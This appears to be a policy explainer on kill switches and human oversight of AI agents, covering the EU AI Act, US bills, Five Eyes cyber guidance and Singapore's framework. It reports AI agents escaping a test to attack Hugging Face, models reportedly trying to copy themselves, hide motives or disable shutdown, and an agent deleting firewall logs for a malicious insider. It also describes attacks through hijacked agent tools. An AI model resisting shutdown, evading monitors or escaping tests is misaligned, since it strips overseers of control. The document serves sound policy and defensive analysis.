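The provider has to enable these "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple scoring program may need less than an agent that acts on its own. The term "safe state" matters for agents because ending an agent's process does not stop payments that are already queued. However, Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt and does not require the provider to prevent a restart, so a system could comply without a full kill switch.

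Article 14 generally forbids users of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

The organisation using a high-risk system also has duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, suspend the system if it appears to present a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system. To prove compliance, the provider prepares technical documentation and completes an assessment before selling the system. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

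Most of these duties were originally set to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### Why most workplace agents are not high-risk

The classification depends mainly on a system's purpose. Annex III covers certain uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A program that sorts job applications would be classed as high-risk. The accounts agent is much more powerful and can send €10 million in a day, but it would not be classed as high-risk because paying suppliers is not on the list.

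Programming agents and agents that schedule meetings usually fall outside as well. Even a listed use can be exempt if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people.

An agent can become high-risk when someone uses it for a new purpose. If a company's personnel department starts using a general office agent to rank job applicants, the company may take on the provider's duties because it has changed the system's purpose. A company that already reviews new tools and data sources should therefore review new purposes too.

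### Three US bills on stopping AI

The three US bills that deal most directly with stopping AI would each put a different party in charge. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would let the federal government order a shutdown. The Stop Rogue AI Act would set standards that help organisations control agents on their own networks, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The AI Emergency Button Act would leave the shutdown decision to the system's developer, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026).

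| | AI Kill Switch Act | Stop Rogue AI Act | AI Emergency Button Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must be able to stop what** | large commercial providers: a costly model, or one user's access to it | federal agencies and contractors: agents they use | sellers of advanced models: the model |
| **Who may order a stop** | the Secretary of Homeland Security | the organisation whose network it is | the developer |
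| **Proof** | confirmation to the government, which then checks it | an up-to-date inventory, verified identities and live monitoring, under standards still to be written | none in the sponsor's public summary |
| **Status** | before Congress | before Congress | blocked from fast passage on 16 September |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the US House of Representatives lists it as H.R. 9917. It would cover a company that meets three conditions:

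- it operates an AI system, or a product containing one, whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million;
- it offers the system to others through a hosted service or a similar connection;
- it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, together with its affiliates.

The company that uses the accounts agent would not qualify, but the supplier of the agent's model probably would. A developer that only publishes a model for others to download might not qualify, although the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers release model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

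The US AI Kill Switch Act would require a covered company to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* adds milder measures to this list, such as cutting the model's computing power or disabling one of its abilities, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider making these milder measures mandatory.

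The Secretary could order a proportionate response after finding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- someone or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system's unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

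Only the second requires harm. A model that hid one trivial action from a monitor would technically qualify, so a great deal would depend on how officials and judges interpreted "proportionate".

The bill followed the attack on Hugging Face but might not cover a repeat of it. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into the company, and the bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that this exception ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting only conduct whose effects stay inside the test.

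After receiving an order, the company would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through audits, operating data, inspections or other forensic work. Verification is much better than taking the company's word, but it would come only after an emergency. The bill does not explicitly require a drill beforehand, so unless the Secretary's rules add one, a company might not find out that its switch doesn't work until it needs it in an emergency.

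A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. No answer from the Secretary within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. After 25 days at the higher rate, a company with the minimum revenue would owe a year's income from the system.

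### Stopping one agent or withdrawing a model

When a provider shuts down a model, it stops every customer's agent that relies on it, whereas a company that stops its own agent interrupts its own work.

Suppose 10,000 companies use a model and a mistaken shutdown costs each of them $10,000, or $100 million in total. If a justified shutdown would prevent a net loss of $100 million, the formula used earlier for the accounts agent gives a threshold of

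100 ÷ (100 + 100) = 50%.

Suspending one customer's account might cost $10,000 if the account has not been hijacked and save $190,000 if it has, so suspension is worthwhile when the chance of a hijack is above 5%. The power to suspend one account is therefore likely to be useful far more often than the power to shut down the model.

When a model is shut down, customers still need their own steps for stopping an agent, such as freezing queued payments. The shutdown also stops any backup agent that runs on the same model. The bill would have the Secretary consider requiring providers to be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, which would reduce that problem.

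Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. This power does not depend on whether any customer's use is high-risk, so it could affect the accounts agent even though Article 14 does not.

### The other US bills

The Stop Rogue AI Act deals more directly with the everyday problems of a company with many agents. It would direct NIST to write standards, within a year, for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it in real time, and withdrawing its access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, but the standards would be voluntary for other companies.

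Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the bill on 3 September, and Gottheimer's office announced its introduction on 9 September. NIST already has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which PYMNTS describes as a roadmap for building and securing agents. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security. Infoblox particularly welcomes standards built on the internet's domain name system, and much of its business is built on that system too. The standards may still be good, but other companies should have a say in them.

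Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that a broad rule could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay. The Senate did not vote on the bill's merits and could still take it up through the ordinary process.

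Drafting can address part of Paul's objection. The cost and revenue conditions in Lieu and Moran's bill exclude small medical programs. But if such a program runs on a large company's model, shutting down that model would still affect the doctor.

Congress is weighing measures that include the AI Kill Switch Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, according to *Legislation to control AI is promising*, a November opinion column (Kyler, 2026). The column also describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require AI companies to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, let the government halt the deployment of higher-risk models, and override some state laws. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act also calls for independent audits. It adds that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and require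 federal approval before the release of any advanced model. Scripps News considers the Sanders bill unlikely to pass.

Another approach is to make companies pay for the damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents. Facing such claims would give a company a financial reason to build a good kill switch, without the government having to specify one.

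### California, Britain and the Seoul commitments

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a full shutdown. The state's executive order on AI of 18 September 2026 is more limited than such a law, because a governor's order directs state agencies and cannot by itself impose a general duty on private developers to install a kill switch.

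The British government has rejected an amendment that would have put a kill switch into law. The NCSC's August advice that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" on their agents is therefore still not legally binding.

The best-known voluntary promise, now mainly of historical interest, came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The promise mostly covered whether to build or release a model, not how to stop one already at work, although some news reports called it a kill switch. The companies set the thresholds themselves, and nobody outside them could order a stop. The main evidence that they were keeping the promise was the safety policies they agreed to publish.

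### The guidance of six cyber agencies

The most detailed official advice for companies that use agents comes from the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. In guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate in May 2026, they recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend controls that prevent an agent approved for such tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself.

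By that standard, the accounts agent should probably not exist in its present form. A cautious company could have the agent match invoices with orders and prepare the payments, while a separate program with fixed rules releases the money. The agencies recommend a similar division into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with strict boundaries between them.

They illustrate the danger with a purchasing agent that has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks these permissions only once, when it introduces the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can now change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent. A control that checked only which agent had made the request would not detect the attack.

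Three of the recommendations deal directly with turning monitoring into control.

**Automatic restriction.** When an agent behaves unexpectedly, software should reduce its permissions without waiting for a person. The ladder of responses for the accounts agent follows this principle. The agencies do not say how unusual the behaviour must be, so each company has to choose its own thresholds and handle the false alarms.

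The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies suggest requiring it where a mistake could do serious damage, such as when resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. A person should also review any request to delete logs before the agent carries it out. In one of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

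For riskier actions, the agencies recommend that several agents agree before one proceeds, and that a person also approve when the stakes are high. Agents that run on the same model can share faults, which makes their agreement less reliable.

**A central decision for each request.** A central program should check an agent's identity and permissions every time the agent requests an action. The agencies describe a customer-service agent that keeps relying on permissions granted at start-up after an attacker has compromised one of its components. The accounts agent's access token had the same weakness, because the bank kept accepting it after the manager had withdrawn access.

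The central program can also fail, and then no agent can work. The agencies recommend that agents stop and call a person when the situation is uncertain, but also that they keep some functions running when others fail. A company has to decide which recommendation applies to each function. For example, the accounts agent could keep reading invoices during such a failure but should not send money.

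The guidance includes no test results, no deadlines for stopping an agent and no certificate to show that a company has followed it. A regulator or customer could still ask why a company had ignored it.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's access and independence in advance, assign responsibility to people, test and monitor the agent, and train those who use it. It also recommends that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and that organisations have a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

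The Singapore framework differs from the six agencies' advice mainly in the choice of tasks. It does not confine agents to low-risk work, but companies should weigh the likelihood and severity of harm for each use. The accounts agent might therefore be acceptable with low payment limits, separate credentials and good approval gates. This approach seems more realistic for companies that already use agents for important work, but it also makes it easier for an overconfident company to justify a bad idea.

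The framework also asks organisations to check that human oversight continues to work. One way to do this would be to plant test requests.

### The dispute over state-ordered shutdown

Supporters of a mandatory switch argue that a private company should not have sole power to decide whether a dangerous system keeps running. A company loses money while its model is off, and the public has no vote on its decision. According to Arab 48's *مشروع قانون أميركي يقترح "زر قتل" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026), Lieu cited a remark by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that the industry has an accelerator but no brake.

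*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, emphasises that developers would have to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, so that it is ready before anyone needs it. The case for this requirement is strong, since even OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down every version of the model family involved in the July attack. It would be stronger if the bill also required drills.

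Lieu also said that the US Commerce Department had temporarily restricted the availability of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, because of their hacking abilities. If so, the government already has some power to intervene. A new law could still help by setting out when officials may act and how a company can appeal.

The most immediate objection is the risk to businesses that depend on a model the government shuts down, which TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points to. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider the danger to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but customers do not have to keep a replacement ready. A hospital that uses a model to handle referrals would have to make its own plans for a shutdown.

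A shutdown may also miss some copies of a model. Semafor notes that models could resist a shutdown by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and reports that they have already tried all three. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run on many computers, so turning off one server is not enough. A company also cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A switch is not enough on its own, but it is still worth having because a provider can cut off the copies it runs itself, which supply most of its customers' agents.

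A government could also misuse the power, for example by threatening a company that had criticised it. The AI Kill Switch Act offers some protection. An order must follow an incident, be proportionate and be reported to Congress, and the company can challenge it in court. But most of the incidents that allow an order don't have to involve harm, and the report has no deadline. An order also takes effect before any judge has seen it and has no expiry date. Congress could reduce the risk by making each order lapse after a few days unless a court extended it.

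Under the bill, the company would carry out the order itself, and Anadolu reports that the government would get no direct access to developers' servers. This helps because a government-controlled switch would attract hackers, who could use it to stop thousands of companies' agents at once. Without such a switch, hackers would have to forge an order, so providers would need a reliable way to verify orders quickly.
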